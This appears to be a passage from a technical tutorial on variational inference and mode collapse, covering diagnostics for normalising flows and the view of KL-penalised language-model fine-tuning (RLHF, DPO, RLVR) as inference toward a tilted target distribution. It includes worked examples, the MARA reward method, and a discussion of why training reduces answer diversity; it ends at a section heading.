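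Chemists use flows called Boltzmann generators to sample the shapes of molecules. *Energy-Weighted Flow Matching* (2025) explains that the original version, from 2019, combined reverse KL with a forward KL estimated from a small set of known samples, partly because reverse KL alone can lose modes. *Temperature-Annealed Boltzmann Generators* (2025) instead trains the flow by reverse KL at 1,200 kelvin, where the modes are better connected, and then lowers the temperature in steps to 300 kelvin. If the least likely point on the path between two shapes is e⁻¹⁰ = 0.00005 times as probable as the shapes themselves at 300 kelvin, it is e⁻²·⁵ = 0.08 times as probable at 1,200. The paper warns that a collapsed flow generally does not recover the missing modes if they are far away.

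### Why the failure is hard to see

A common way to check an approximation is to compute importance weights, p̃(x)/q(x), at samples from q. If q matches p, all the weights are equal. The effective sample size summarises how much they vary:

ESS = (average weight)² / (average squared weight)

It is 100% when the weights are equal, and close to zero when a few of them dominate.

As an earlier section showed, the weights are also nearly equal if q sits exactly on one well-separated mode. For q = N(4, 1) and a target that mixes N(−4, 1) and N(4, 1) equally, the ESS estimated from 10,000 samples is almost always very close to 100%. The exact fraction is about 6 × 10⁻²⁸ because points near −4 have enormous weights, but no realistic number of samples from q would include one.

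An approximation that covers every mode can look much worse. Suppose the target has two equal modes far apart in 50 dimensions, each a Gaussian with variance 1.

| Approximation | ESS estimated from samples of q | Reverse KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| One mode, fitted exactly | 100% | 0.69 |
| Both modes, standard deviations 20% too large | 9% | 1.88 |

Both scores favour the approximation that has lost half of the target.

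The same thing happens in *Beyond ELBOs*, on a target whose ten modes correspond to images of the handwritten digits. The benchmark scores mode coverage from 0, when all the samples belong to one digit, to 1, when they are spread evenly. A Gaussian mixture fitted by reverse KL had the highest ELBO, at −7.1, but its coverage was only 0.16. A flow trained with annealing and an alpha-divergence had an ELBO of −11.4 and a coverage of 0.92. The flow also did better on the evidence upper bound, which is based on forward KL, with 12 against the mixture's 143 (lower is better).

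This blind spot also affects annealing. Fogliani and colleagues mention a schedule that adjusts its speed according to the effective sample size. Such a schedule can slow down when q lags behind the changing target, but after q has lost a mode completely, the effective sample size recovers and no longer reflects the problem.

More reliable checks need information from outside q. Nicoli and colleagues estimate the share of the target that q covers by multiplying the average of p̃/q over samples from q by the average of q/p̃ over samples from p. The unknown constant Z cancels. The result is close to 1 if q covers everything and about 0.5 if q has lost one of two equal modes. They found a value of about 0.5 for the collapsed flow on the small grid. But this method requires samples from every mode of the target, and the coverage score in *Beyond ELBOs* requires knowing the modes in advance.

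Without that information, an analyst can still compare runs from different starting points. If two runs end on separate modes, each has missed something, even if both have an effective sample size of 100%. The runs are still useful, and Hackett and colleagues build mixtures out of collapsed flows. If the modes do not overlap, the best weight for each run is proportional to exp(ELBO), and the mixture's ELBO is

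log( exp(ELBO₁) + exp(ELBO₂) )

If a target has two modes with weights 0.8 and 0.2, and two runs each fit one mode exactly, their ELBOs are 0.22 and 1.61 below log Z. The formula then gives the runs weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the mixture matches the target. The mixture would still miss any mode that none of the runs found, and its ELBO would not show this.

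## Fine-tuning a language model with a KL penalty as variational inference

Like the earlier examples from statistics and physics, fine-tuning a language model with a KL penalty is a variational inference problem. Its target distribution depends on the reward and the original model.

### Language models and how developers train them

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It assigns each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability that depends on the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.18. It is therefore easy to sample a text and to compute its probability. Below, π(y) is the probability that a model π answers a fixed prompt with y.

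After pretraining, a model can continue a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. *Supervised fine-tuning* continues the same kind of training on examples of good answers, so it also minimises a forward KL. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 this way with about 13,000 prompts.

They then used *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings by scoring each answer. The difference between two scores is the log odds that a person prefers the first answer, so a difference of 1 means a 73% chance. Finally, they trained the language model to produce answers with high scores. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained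 in these stages to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains a language model on pairwise comparisons without a separate reward model. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), which named the method, sets the reward at 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

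For tasks with checkable answers, a common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If 5% of a model's answers to a problem are correct, pass@1 is 5% and pass@20 is 64%. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n samples, counting the c correct ones and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

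where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. Variety helps when k is large, because one success is enough. For one model, the best sampling temperature, which sets how random the choice of tokens is, was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

### Maximising reward alone

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) starts from the simplest objective, the average reward E_π[r(y)]. A model maximises it by putting all the probability on the answers with the highest reward, so if one answer is best, the optimal model always gives it. If several tie, any division of the probability among them is optimal.

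They call this distribution collapse and stress that a better reward would not prevent it. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, moving probability from the second-best answer to the best would raise the average reward, however small the difference between them. Earlier experiments on translation, dialogue, code generation and other tasks had found that text was less fluent and less varied after such training.

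Korbak and colleagues concede that there is a case for saying that someone who wants a translation may need only the best one, but they reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is. The most probable output is also often poor, and methods that compare many samples can improve on it.

### The KL penalty and the tilted target

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty:

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) ] − β KL(π||π₀)

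Here π₀ is the reference model, usually the model from the previous training stage, and β is the penalty coefficient. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that in 2026 this kind of penalty was still the most popular way to restrain RLHF.

The optimum is the tilted target:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β )

To see why, take logs and solve for the reward:

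r(y) = β log π*(y) − β log π₀(y) + β log Z

Substitute this into J, and write the penalty as an average over π:

J(π) = E_π[ β log π*(y) − β log π₀(y) + β log Z ] − β E_π[ log π(y) − log π₀(y) ]

The terms with log π₀ cancel, and log Z is a constant, so

J(π) = β log Z − β E_π[ log π(y) − log π*(y) ] = β log Z − β KL(π||π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π = π*. The highest possible score is therefore β log Z, and any other model scores exactly β KL(π||π*) lower. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also proves a form of this result. The identity holds separately for each prompt, with a different Z.

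Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues also prove the equivalence in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. They note that a 2019 paper on RLHF had briefly mentioned the optimal distribution without deriving it.

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty involves two KL divergences that are easy to confuse. Developers add the first, KL(π||π₀), to the objective as a penalty, and it is zero before training starts. Training on this objective minimises the second, KL(π||π*), which is zero only if the model reaches the target π*. Both are averages over the model's own answers. The mode-seeking behaviour described in earlier sections concerns the second, because π* is the distribution to be approximated.

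### The same quantities in Bayesian terms

Each part of the fine-tuning problem has a counterpart in Bayesian inference.

| Bayesian inference | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Prior | Reference model, π₀ |
| Likelihood | exp(r/β) |
| Evidence (normalising constant) | Z |
| Posterior | Tilted target, π* |
| Approximation, q | Model in training, π |
| ELBO | J/β |

The last row follows from the second form of the ELBO given earlier, the average log-likelihood minus the KL to the prior. Substituting r/β for the log-likelihood gives E_π[r]/β − KL(π||π₀), which is J/β. Korbak and colleagues use "evidence" to mean exp(r/β) rather than Z, but the mathematics is the same.

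The training algorithms match too. For each sampled answer, the program subtracts β log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) from the reward, and the simplest update follows the gradient

∇J = E_π[ ∇log π(y) · ( r(y) − β log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) ) ]

This is β times the score-function gradient of the ELBO, with π₀ exp(r/β) as the unnormalised target. Ouyang et al. and *Tulu 3* use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a more elaborate algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model.

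### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their rewards are 0, 1 and 1, and β = 0.5. The factor exp(r/β) is 1 for A and e² ≈ 7.39 for B and C. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.6, 2.22 and 0.74, which add up to Z = 3.56. Dividing by Z gives target probabilities of about 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21.

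The table compares five possible models.

| Model (A, B, C) | Average reward | KL to reference | J | KL to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.469 |
| Target (0.17, 0.62, 0.21) | 0.83 | 0.394 | 0.634 | 0 |
| (0, 0.75, 0.25) | 1 | 0.916 | 0.542 | 0.185 |
| (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1.060 | 0.470 | 0.329 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1.204 | 0.398 | 0.473 |

In every row, J is 0.634 minus half the KL to the target. The fully collapsed model in the last row gets the maximum reward, but its J is slightly lower than the untrained reference model's.

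B and C have equal rewards, so they keep their original ratio of three to one. An even split would be more varied, but it has a lower J than the 0.75–0.25 split.

### How DPO uses the target

DPO starts from the formula for the reward in the derivation above. The chance that a person prefers answer y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the unknown log Z cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log( π*(y₁)/π₀(y₁) ) − β log( π*(y₂)/π₀(y₂) ) )

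where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). For B against A in the example, the expression inside σ is 0.5 × log(0.62/0.3) − 0.5 × log(0.17/0.6) = 0.37 + 0.63 = 1. This is the difference between their rewards, and it gives a preference of 73%.

DPO replaces π* with the model being trained, π, and adjusts π to maximise the probability of the recorded preferences. If people's choices follow this formula and the data cover enough pairs of answers, the optimum is the tilted target. But DPO fits a fixed set of comparisons by maximum likelihood rather than minimising the reverse KL to the target, so arguments about mode-seeking do not automatically apply to it.

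### Choosing a target and approximating it

According to Korbak and colleagues, the main benefit of the Bayesian view is that it separates choosing a target distribution from choosing how to sample from it. An exponentiated reward is only one way to define the target. If the only requirement is that a chatbot never swears, the target can be the reference model with every text containing a swear word removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one.

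Fine-tuning is one way to approximate a target. Another is rejection sampling, which draws answers from the reference model and discards some at random. In the three-answer example, it would keep A with probability e⁻² = 0.135 and always keep B and C. Of 100 draws, about 8 A's, 30 B's and 10 C's would remain, in the proportions of the tilted target. This needs no training, but it discards most of the draws when good answers are rare.

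*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies a more efficient sampling method to language models that carry out multi-step tasks. The algorithm runs several attempts in parallel, and a separate network estimates how much reward each unfinished attempt will earn. At intervals, the algorithm drops weak attempts and duplicates strong ones. With exact estimates and enough attempts, the results would follow the tilted target. The method works without access to the model's weights. On three benchmarks it beat prompting methods and, with enough computation, models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. In the experiments, however, Hwang and colleagues keep only the best attempt, so the final outputs are not samples from the target.

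Separating the two decisions also distinguishes two kinds of failure. The model in the example approximates the target badly if it always answers B. If it matches the target but its users wanted B and C equally often, the developers chose the wrong target. Reaching the objective's maximum, β log Z, would rule out only the first failure.

### Does the penalty preserve diversity?

Korbak and colleagues say that the variational inference view explains why fine-tuning with a KL penalty keeps the fluency and diversity of the original model. Rafailov and colleagues also say that the penalty prevents mode collapse onto single high-reward answers. Ouyang and colleagues use the penalty for another reason, to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward model.

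The claim about diversity is correct when the comparison is with maximising reward alone. For any positive β and finite rewards, the tilted target gives some probability to every answer the reference model can produce, though that probability may be tiny, depending on β. The claim also applies only to the target, and a trained model may miss some of the target's modes, as the normalising flows in the previous section did.

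Staying close to the reference model can reduce diversity. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty biases the result and can lead to "preference collapse", in which minority preferences almost disappear. Suppose 70% of people prefer one answer and 30% another, and β = 1. If the reference model finds the two answers equally likely, the target reproduces the 70–30 split. If the reference model gives the first answer a probability of 90%, the target gives it 95%.

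Korbak and colleagues also argue that RLHF succeeds because of the KL term, not reward maximisation. They reason that reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty, while methods that minimise forward KL to a target work well without being reinforcement learning. The first point is weaker than it looks, since *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the reference. Some developers leave the penalty out. *DéjàQ* (2026) includes it in the RLVR objective, while *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) writes the objective as average reward alone.

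Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary. It offers little guidance on settings such as β, and it takes the reward model as given, although people often disagree about which answer is better. It also does not explain why Bai and colleagues found that average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL to the reference model during RLHF training.

If rewards under the reference model follow a Gaussian with standard deviation s, tilting raises the average reward by s²/β, and the KL to the reference is s²/(2β²). The gain is therefore s√(2KL), so it grows with the square root of the KL. This only partly explains what Bai and colleagues observed, because it compares the targets for different values of β, whereas they tracked models during training.

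### How literally to take "Bayesian"

In ordinary Bayesian inference, the likelihood is the probability of the observed data. Korbak and colleagues instead use the probability that an answer y is "optimal", which they define as exp(r(y)), assuming that the reward r(y) is never positive. If r(y) is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1, the tilted target is the reference model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive.

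Most rewards have no such meaning. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the target unchanged, so in the three-answer example we can use −1, 0 and 0, which give likelihoods of 0.135, 1 and 1. But nobody observed an event that has a 13.5% chance under answer A. That number depends on the choice of β, and halving β would change it to 1.8%, as if the same evidence had been observed twice. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues describe β as a setting without a clear meaning. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025), which uses the same construction for planning, explicitly assumes the exponential form.

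*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) treats fine-tuning more literally as inference. Its target is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the answer being good, where "good" means that a person would prefer it to a fixed comparison answer. Suppose 99% of people would prefer answer D to the comparison answer and 99.9% would prefer answer E. With β = 1, the usual reward multiplies the probability of E relative to D by about 10, whereas conditioning on "good" multiplies it by only 0.999/0.99 ≈ 1.01. The paper therefore replaces the reward with the log probability that the answer is good. In its experiments, this produced more helpful and harmless models than the usual reward.

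Automatically checked rewards come closest to a real observation, that the answer is correct. The final 8-billion-parameter model in *Tulu 3* was trained with a reward of 10 for a correct answer and β = 0.05, so the target multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷. That target is practically the same as the reference model's distribution given that the answer is correct. The trained model did not get near this target. Its accuracy on a test of school mathematics problems rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the developers chose a version from before the end of training. In their experiments, average scores across all benchmarks usually fell as the model moved further from the reference.

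## Which answers the fine-tuning target favours

Even a model that matched its target perfectly would lose diversity if the target were narrow. In KL-penalised fine-tuning, the target is the reference model's distribution multiplied by exp(r/β) and normalised. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that under common settings this target concentrates on one kind of high-reward answer.

### The ratio between two answers

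Take two answers to the same prompt, y₁ and y₂. The target gives each a probability of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. When we divide one by the other, Z cancels, and taking logs gives

log( π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) ) = log( π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

We can compute the right-hand side from the reference model and the rewards, without knowing Z.

If the reference model finds the two answers equally likely, the first term is zero and only the rewards matter. GX-Chen and colleagues consider a reward gap of 0.1 with β = 0.001, a value they describe as common. The target then makes the better answer e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. If the rewards come from a reward model like the one in the previous section, a gap of 0.1 means that only 52.5% of people would prefer the better answer, yet the target gives the other answer almost no probability.

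The size of this effect depends heavily on β. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* gives a fixed β of 0.05 as the current setting in open-instruct, an open-source training program. At that value, the same gap makes the better answer only 7.4 times as likely. The scale of the rewards matters just as much, because multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on the target as dividing β by 10.

### Answers with equal rewards

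When a program checks the answers, all the correct ones usually earn the same reward. For any two correct answers, the second term in the formula is then zero, so the target keeps the reference model's ratio between them, whatever the value of β. Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely, but it doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out what happens as β approaches zero when the rewards are 1 and 0. The target approaches the reference model's distribution restricted to correct answers. Among all distributions that give only correct answers, this one has the lowest KL to the reference model. If a share a of the reference model's answers are correct, the share in the target is

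a e^(1/β) / ( 1 − a + a e^(1/β) )

For 90% of the target's answers to be correct, β must be about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and about 0.46 if it is right half the time.

An entropy bonus does change the ratio between equally rewarded answers. If the objective also includes η times the model's entropy, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the target is proportional to

π₀(y)^( β/(β+η) ) exp( r(y)/(β+η) )

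With η = β, a probability ratio of 1,000 to 1 between two correct answers shrinks to about 32 to 1. With an entropy bonus and no KL penalty, all correct answers are equally likely, including texts the reference model would almost never produce, such as a correct answer surrounded by nonsense that the checker ignores. Small differences in reward still affect probability ratios exponentially, with β + η in place of β.

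### When the rarer answer has the higher reward

If y₂ is rarer than y₁ under the reference model but earns a higher reward, the two terms in the formula have opposite signs. They cancel at exactly one value of β:

β = ( r(y₂) − r(y₁) ) / log( π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) )

GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that chooses among 100 tokens. One group of tokens has a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of about −4.05 each under the reference model. Another group has a reward of 1 and a log probability of about −5.95 each, so each of its tokens is 6.7 times rarer. According to the formula, tokens from the two groups are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132. A token from the second group should be 0.79 times as likely as one from the first at β = 0.15, 1.8 times as likely at β = 0.1, and about 10¹⁰ times as likely at β = 0.01. When the researchers trained the toy model at β = 0.15 and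 β = 0.1, the more likely group switched as predicted.

The three-answer example from the previous section shows both effects. The reference model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to answers A, B and C. The table shows the target with the original rewards and with C's reward raised from 1 to 1.1.

| β | Target (A, B, C) with rewards 0, 1, 1 | Target (A, B, C) with rewards 0, 1, 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
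| 2 | (0.48, 0.39, 0.13) | (0.47, 0.39, 0.14) |
| 0.5 | (0.17, 0.62, 0.21) | (0.16, 0.60, 0.24) |
| 0.1 | (0.00, 0.75, 0.25) | (0.00, 0.52, 0.48) |
| 0.05 | (0.00, 0.75, 0.25) | (0.00, 0.29, 0.71) |
| 0.01 | (0.00, 0.75, 0.25) | (0.00, 0.0001, 0.9999) |

If B and C have equal rewards, lowering β further changes nothing once A has disappeared. With the higher reward for C, lowering β first evens out the split between B and C, until they are equally likely at β = 0.1/log 3 ≈ 0.091, and then makes B disappear. If C's reward were 0.9 instead, no value of β would make the two equally likely, because C would be both rarer and worse than B.

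### Penalising forward KL instead

Since forward KL is mode-covering, some researchers have used it as the penalty in the hope of keeping more diversity:

J_F(π) = E_π[ r(y) ] − β KL(π₀||π)

GX-Chen and colleagues add that group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, may include this penalty by accident.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise J_F. The derivative with respect to π(y), which is r(y) + βπ₀(y)/π(y), must therefore equal the same constant c for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives a different target:

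π_F(y) = β π₀(y) / ( c − r(y) )

Here c is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula for an ideal training step that raises the reward while staying close to the current model.

In the three-answer example with the original rewards and β = 0.5, c is 1.26 and the forward-KL target is (0.24, 0.57, 0.19). B is still three times as likely as C, because answers with equal rewards have the same denominator. With C's reward at 1.1 and β = 0.01, the target is (0.005, 0.030, 0.965). This is still highly concentrated, but B has 3% of the probability, compared with 0.01% under a reverse-KL penalty. As β approaches zero, the probability of lower-reward answers falls roughly in proportion to β under a forward-KL penalty and exponentially in 1/β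 under a reverse-KL penalty.

The forward-KL penalty also has a weakness, which *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) describes as vulnerability to excessive rewards. Suppose a fourth answer, D, has a probability of one in a billion under the reference model and earns a reward of 2 by exploiting a fault in the checker. If the other rewards stay the same and β = 0.5, D has a probability of about 15 in a billion in the reverse-KL target and 65% in the forward-KL target. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers, which almost never include D, so the model can make D very common while incurring only a small penalty, as long as it leaves some probability on A, B and C.

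Training with this penalty does not minimise a forward KL either. The gradient is

∇J_F = E_π[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ] + β E_π₀[ ∇log π(y) ]

The second term is the same as in supervised training on the reference model's answers, but the first still averages over the trained model's own answers. We can ask whether the sum is nevertheless the gradient of a forward KL to some other distribution, h. Minimising KL(h||π) has a derivative of h(y)/π(y), up to a constant. Setting this equal to the derivative of J_F, up to a constant k, gives

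h(y) = β π₀(y) + ( r(y) − k ) π(y)

This depends on π, so h changes whenever the model does, unless every answer has the same reward. To minimise forward KL to the tilted target, developers would instead need to train on samples from that target. Some methods approximate this by sampling many answers and training on the best ones.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that the KL penalty determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimises. The 2025 preprint of this conference paper emphasised β, the rewards and the reference probabilities more than the type of KL. Both versions conclude that under common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards for correct answers, either type of KL penalty tends to produce a target concentrated on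 one high-reward region.

### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the rewards so that all good answers are equally likely in the target. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), counts an answer as good if its reward is at least some threshold. It then picks an anchor z, the good answer with the highest probability under the reference model, and gives every good answer y the reward

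r̄(y) = r(z) + β log( π₀(z)/π₀(y) )

Other answers keep their original rewards. For a good answer, π₀(y) exp(r̄(y)/β) equals π₀(z) exp(r(z)/β), which is the same for every y.

In the three-answer example with the original rewards and β = 0.5, B is the anchor and C's reward rises from 1 to 1 + 0.5 × log 3 = 1.55. The target becomes (0.12, 0.44, 0.44). Rewards change less when β is smaller. At β = 0.001, a good answer that is a thousand times rarer than the anchor gets a bonus of only 0.007.

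A training program cannot search every possible text for the anchor, so it uses the best candidate in each batch of sampled answers. If the range of rewards is unknown, it can set the threshold at a high percentile of the batch. With a reverse-KL penalty, the update for a good answer uses

r(z) + β log π₀(z) − β log π(y)

Apart from a constant for the batch, this is an entropy bonus that applies only to good answers, whereas an ordinary entropy bonus also rewards the model for spreading probability over bad ones.

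MARA has two drawbacks. Its target does not reflect differences in quality above the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.8, answers with rewards of 0.81 and 0.99 get the same probability. It also equalises the probabilities of individual texts rather than of kinds of solution. If one method of solving a problem has 1,000 acceptable wordings and another has 10, the target makes the first method 100 times as likely.

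### Tests on language models and molecules

In their simplest language-model test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to choose 1 or 2 with equal probability. A correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They tried several random seeds and values of β from 0.001 to 0.03. With the ordinary objective, most runs reached a reward of about 1, but all except one gave only a single number by the end, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. With MARA, many runs learned the format and gave 1 and 2 about equally often.

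The prompts in the second test had no single correct answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model on 10,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They then sampled ten answers to each prompt in a separate test set and scored them with a different reward model. GRPO and RLOO are standard training algorithms that compare each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt.

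| Model | Reward on test prompts | Variety of wording | Difference in meaning | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Both versions of MARA beat GRPO and RLOO on reward, variety of wording and the number of distinct answers. Difference in meaning, measured as the average distance between numerical representations of the answers, fell in every trained model and was lowest for MARA with a reverse-KL penalty. There was little collapse to repair on the other measures, since ordinary training increased the variety of wording and reduced the number of distinct answers by at most 0.13. The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25,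 so only the forward-KL version's gain is large compared with the noise.

The third test was molecule design, in which a chemical language model writes molecules as strings of characters. The reward combines predicted binding to a protein with drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. Each method could evaluate 10,000 molecules. On the first of two tasks, REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method, found an average of 6,569 different molecules with a reward of at least 0.8, and adding MARA raised this to 6,834. On the second task, which allowed only one common type of chemical reaction, MARA raised the number from 5,433 to 5,635. Broader measures of structural variety hardly changed.

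These figures come from runs with the lowest of three weights on the reward. At that weight, MARA found more molecules on both tasks and at both reward thresholds, 0.8 and 0.85. Across all three weights, it found more in nine of twelve comparisons and fewer in the other three, all at the middle weight.

### Can the target explain a complete collapse?

The 1-or-2 task is a good test of the argument because the formula gives the target's ratio exactly. If 80% of the starting model's valid answers are 1, then 80% of the target's are too, at every β. The entropy of the choice would be 0.50 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69. The target would be almost completely collapsed only if the starting model already were. If 99% of the starting model's valid answers were 1, the entropy would be 0.06 nats.

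Keeping the original ratio therefore does not by itself predict that nearly every run ends with a single number, and it cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, the less likely number in the target. But changing the target did make a difference, since MARA kept both numbers in many runs with the same values of β. Most plausibly, the original target favoured 1 and training made that preference much stronger.

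The objective does little to prevent this. In the 80–20 case, a model that always answers 1 has a reverse KL to the target of about log(1/0.8) = 0.22 nats. By the identity in the previous section, its J is lower than the target's by β times this amount. At β = 0.01 the difference is 0.0022, compared with a reward of 1 for a valid answer. Dymetman makes the general point that, as β approaches zero, the difference in J between two models that are always correct disappears, even though the difference in their reverse KLs does not. Such a small difference in J may not be enough to counter random drift between equally rewarded answers, which the next section discusses.

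Training can also collapse without any randomness. In Dymetman's example, a model generates three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and the result is correct if the first and last match. Each token depends only on the one before it, so the model cannot represent the target. Trained with exact gradients, the model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 at β = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1. Restricting the reference model to correct answers would put about 49% on the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222.

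Covering those sequences would have made this model much less accurate. The version with the lowest forward KL to the correct answers was correct only 39% of the time. A more flexible model that could represent the target also collapsed at small β when training started from the reference model, but it collapsed much less when training started from a solution for a moderate β.

Small differences in success rate may also become very important when the model is limited in what it can change. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* analyses a stage of training in which the model changes how often it uses each strategy but writes roughly the same answers within each one. A strategy's average reward is then its success rate, and two strategies rarely have exactly the same success rate.

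Suppose the reference model uses two strategies equally often, and they succeed 90% and 80% of the time. In the full target at β = 0.01, wrong answers have negligible probability and the strategies have 53% and 47%. If the model can only change how often it uses each strategy, the formula applies to their average rewards, and the optimal mix favours the first by e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. Training can therefore unbalance the strategies even when all correct answers earn the same reward.

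Dymetman notes another common observation that the target doesn't explain: after training with verifiable rewards, pass@k for large k sometimes falls below that of the starting model. For any problem the reference model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, the target raises the chance of a correct answer, and so raises pass@k for every k. For example, if the reference model is right 5% of the time and β = 0.5, an answer sampled from the target is right 28% of the time. A model with a lower pass@k than its reference model therefore has not reached the target, at least if the training reward measures the same thing as the test.

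### How the penalty can protect diversity

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues. It argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because the optimum gives every possible action a probability above zero. The optimum does do this, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ would never appear in practice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a position in between. It argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, that the penalty only opposes this pressure, and that developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

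All of these positions are compatible with the log-ratio formula, but they use different standards. Compared with maximising reward alone, the penalty protects diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues set a higher standard, under which a target is multimodal only if all high-reward answers have high probability. A reference model that makes one correct answer a thousand times as likely as another already fails this standard, and so does a target that preserves the ratio, even though fine-tuning did not create the imbalance.

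β determines how much probability the penalty preserves for answers with lower rewards. Suppose two good answers have rewards of 1 and 0.9, a bad one has a reward of 0, and the reference model gives all three the same probability. At β = 0.05, the target gives the good answers 88% and 12%, and the bad one about two in a billion. At β = 0.01, the second good answer gets only 0.005%. At β = 0.5, the good answers get 51% and 42%, but the bad one gets 7%. A moderate value such as 0.05 works well here, but it may not when bad answers far outnumber good ones, because their small probabilities add up.

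Strengthening the penalty also makes it harder to improve accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems and found that a strong KL penalty preserved the variety of correct answers but severely limited the gain in reward. Suppose, for example, that the reference model is right 10% of the time. Raising this to 90%, without changing the relative probabilities among correct answers or among wrong ones, gives a KL divergence from the reference model of 1.76 nats. Also dropping a correct answer that holds a fifth of the probability among correct answers adds only about 0.20 nats. Most of the penalty therefore comes from the improvement in accuracy that the developers want.

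Huang and colleagues instead penalise only the KL between the trained and reference models' distributions over correct answers. In the example, this penalises the lost answer but not the rise in accuracy. In their experiments, it allowed higher accuracy than an ordinary KL penalty that preserved a similar variety of correct answers. Training without any penalty gave higher accuracy on problems like those in the training set, but pass@k collapsed on much harder competition problems.

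## How training on the model's own samples narrows its output

Training can drop answers that the optimum of its objective would keep. The simplest case is training with automatically checked rewards and no KL penalty (β = 0). Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use this setup in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, omitting the penalty because earlier work found that it can do harm when the reward is exact.

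When β = 0 and rewards are 1 and 0, the objective is the probability of a correct answer, so any division of probability among the correct answers is optimal. A positive β would favour the reference model's ratios between them. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that without it, the division the model learns depends entirely on the training procedure.

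### Drift between two correct answers

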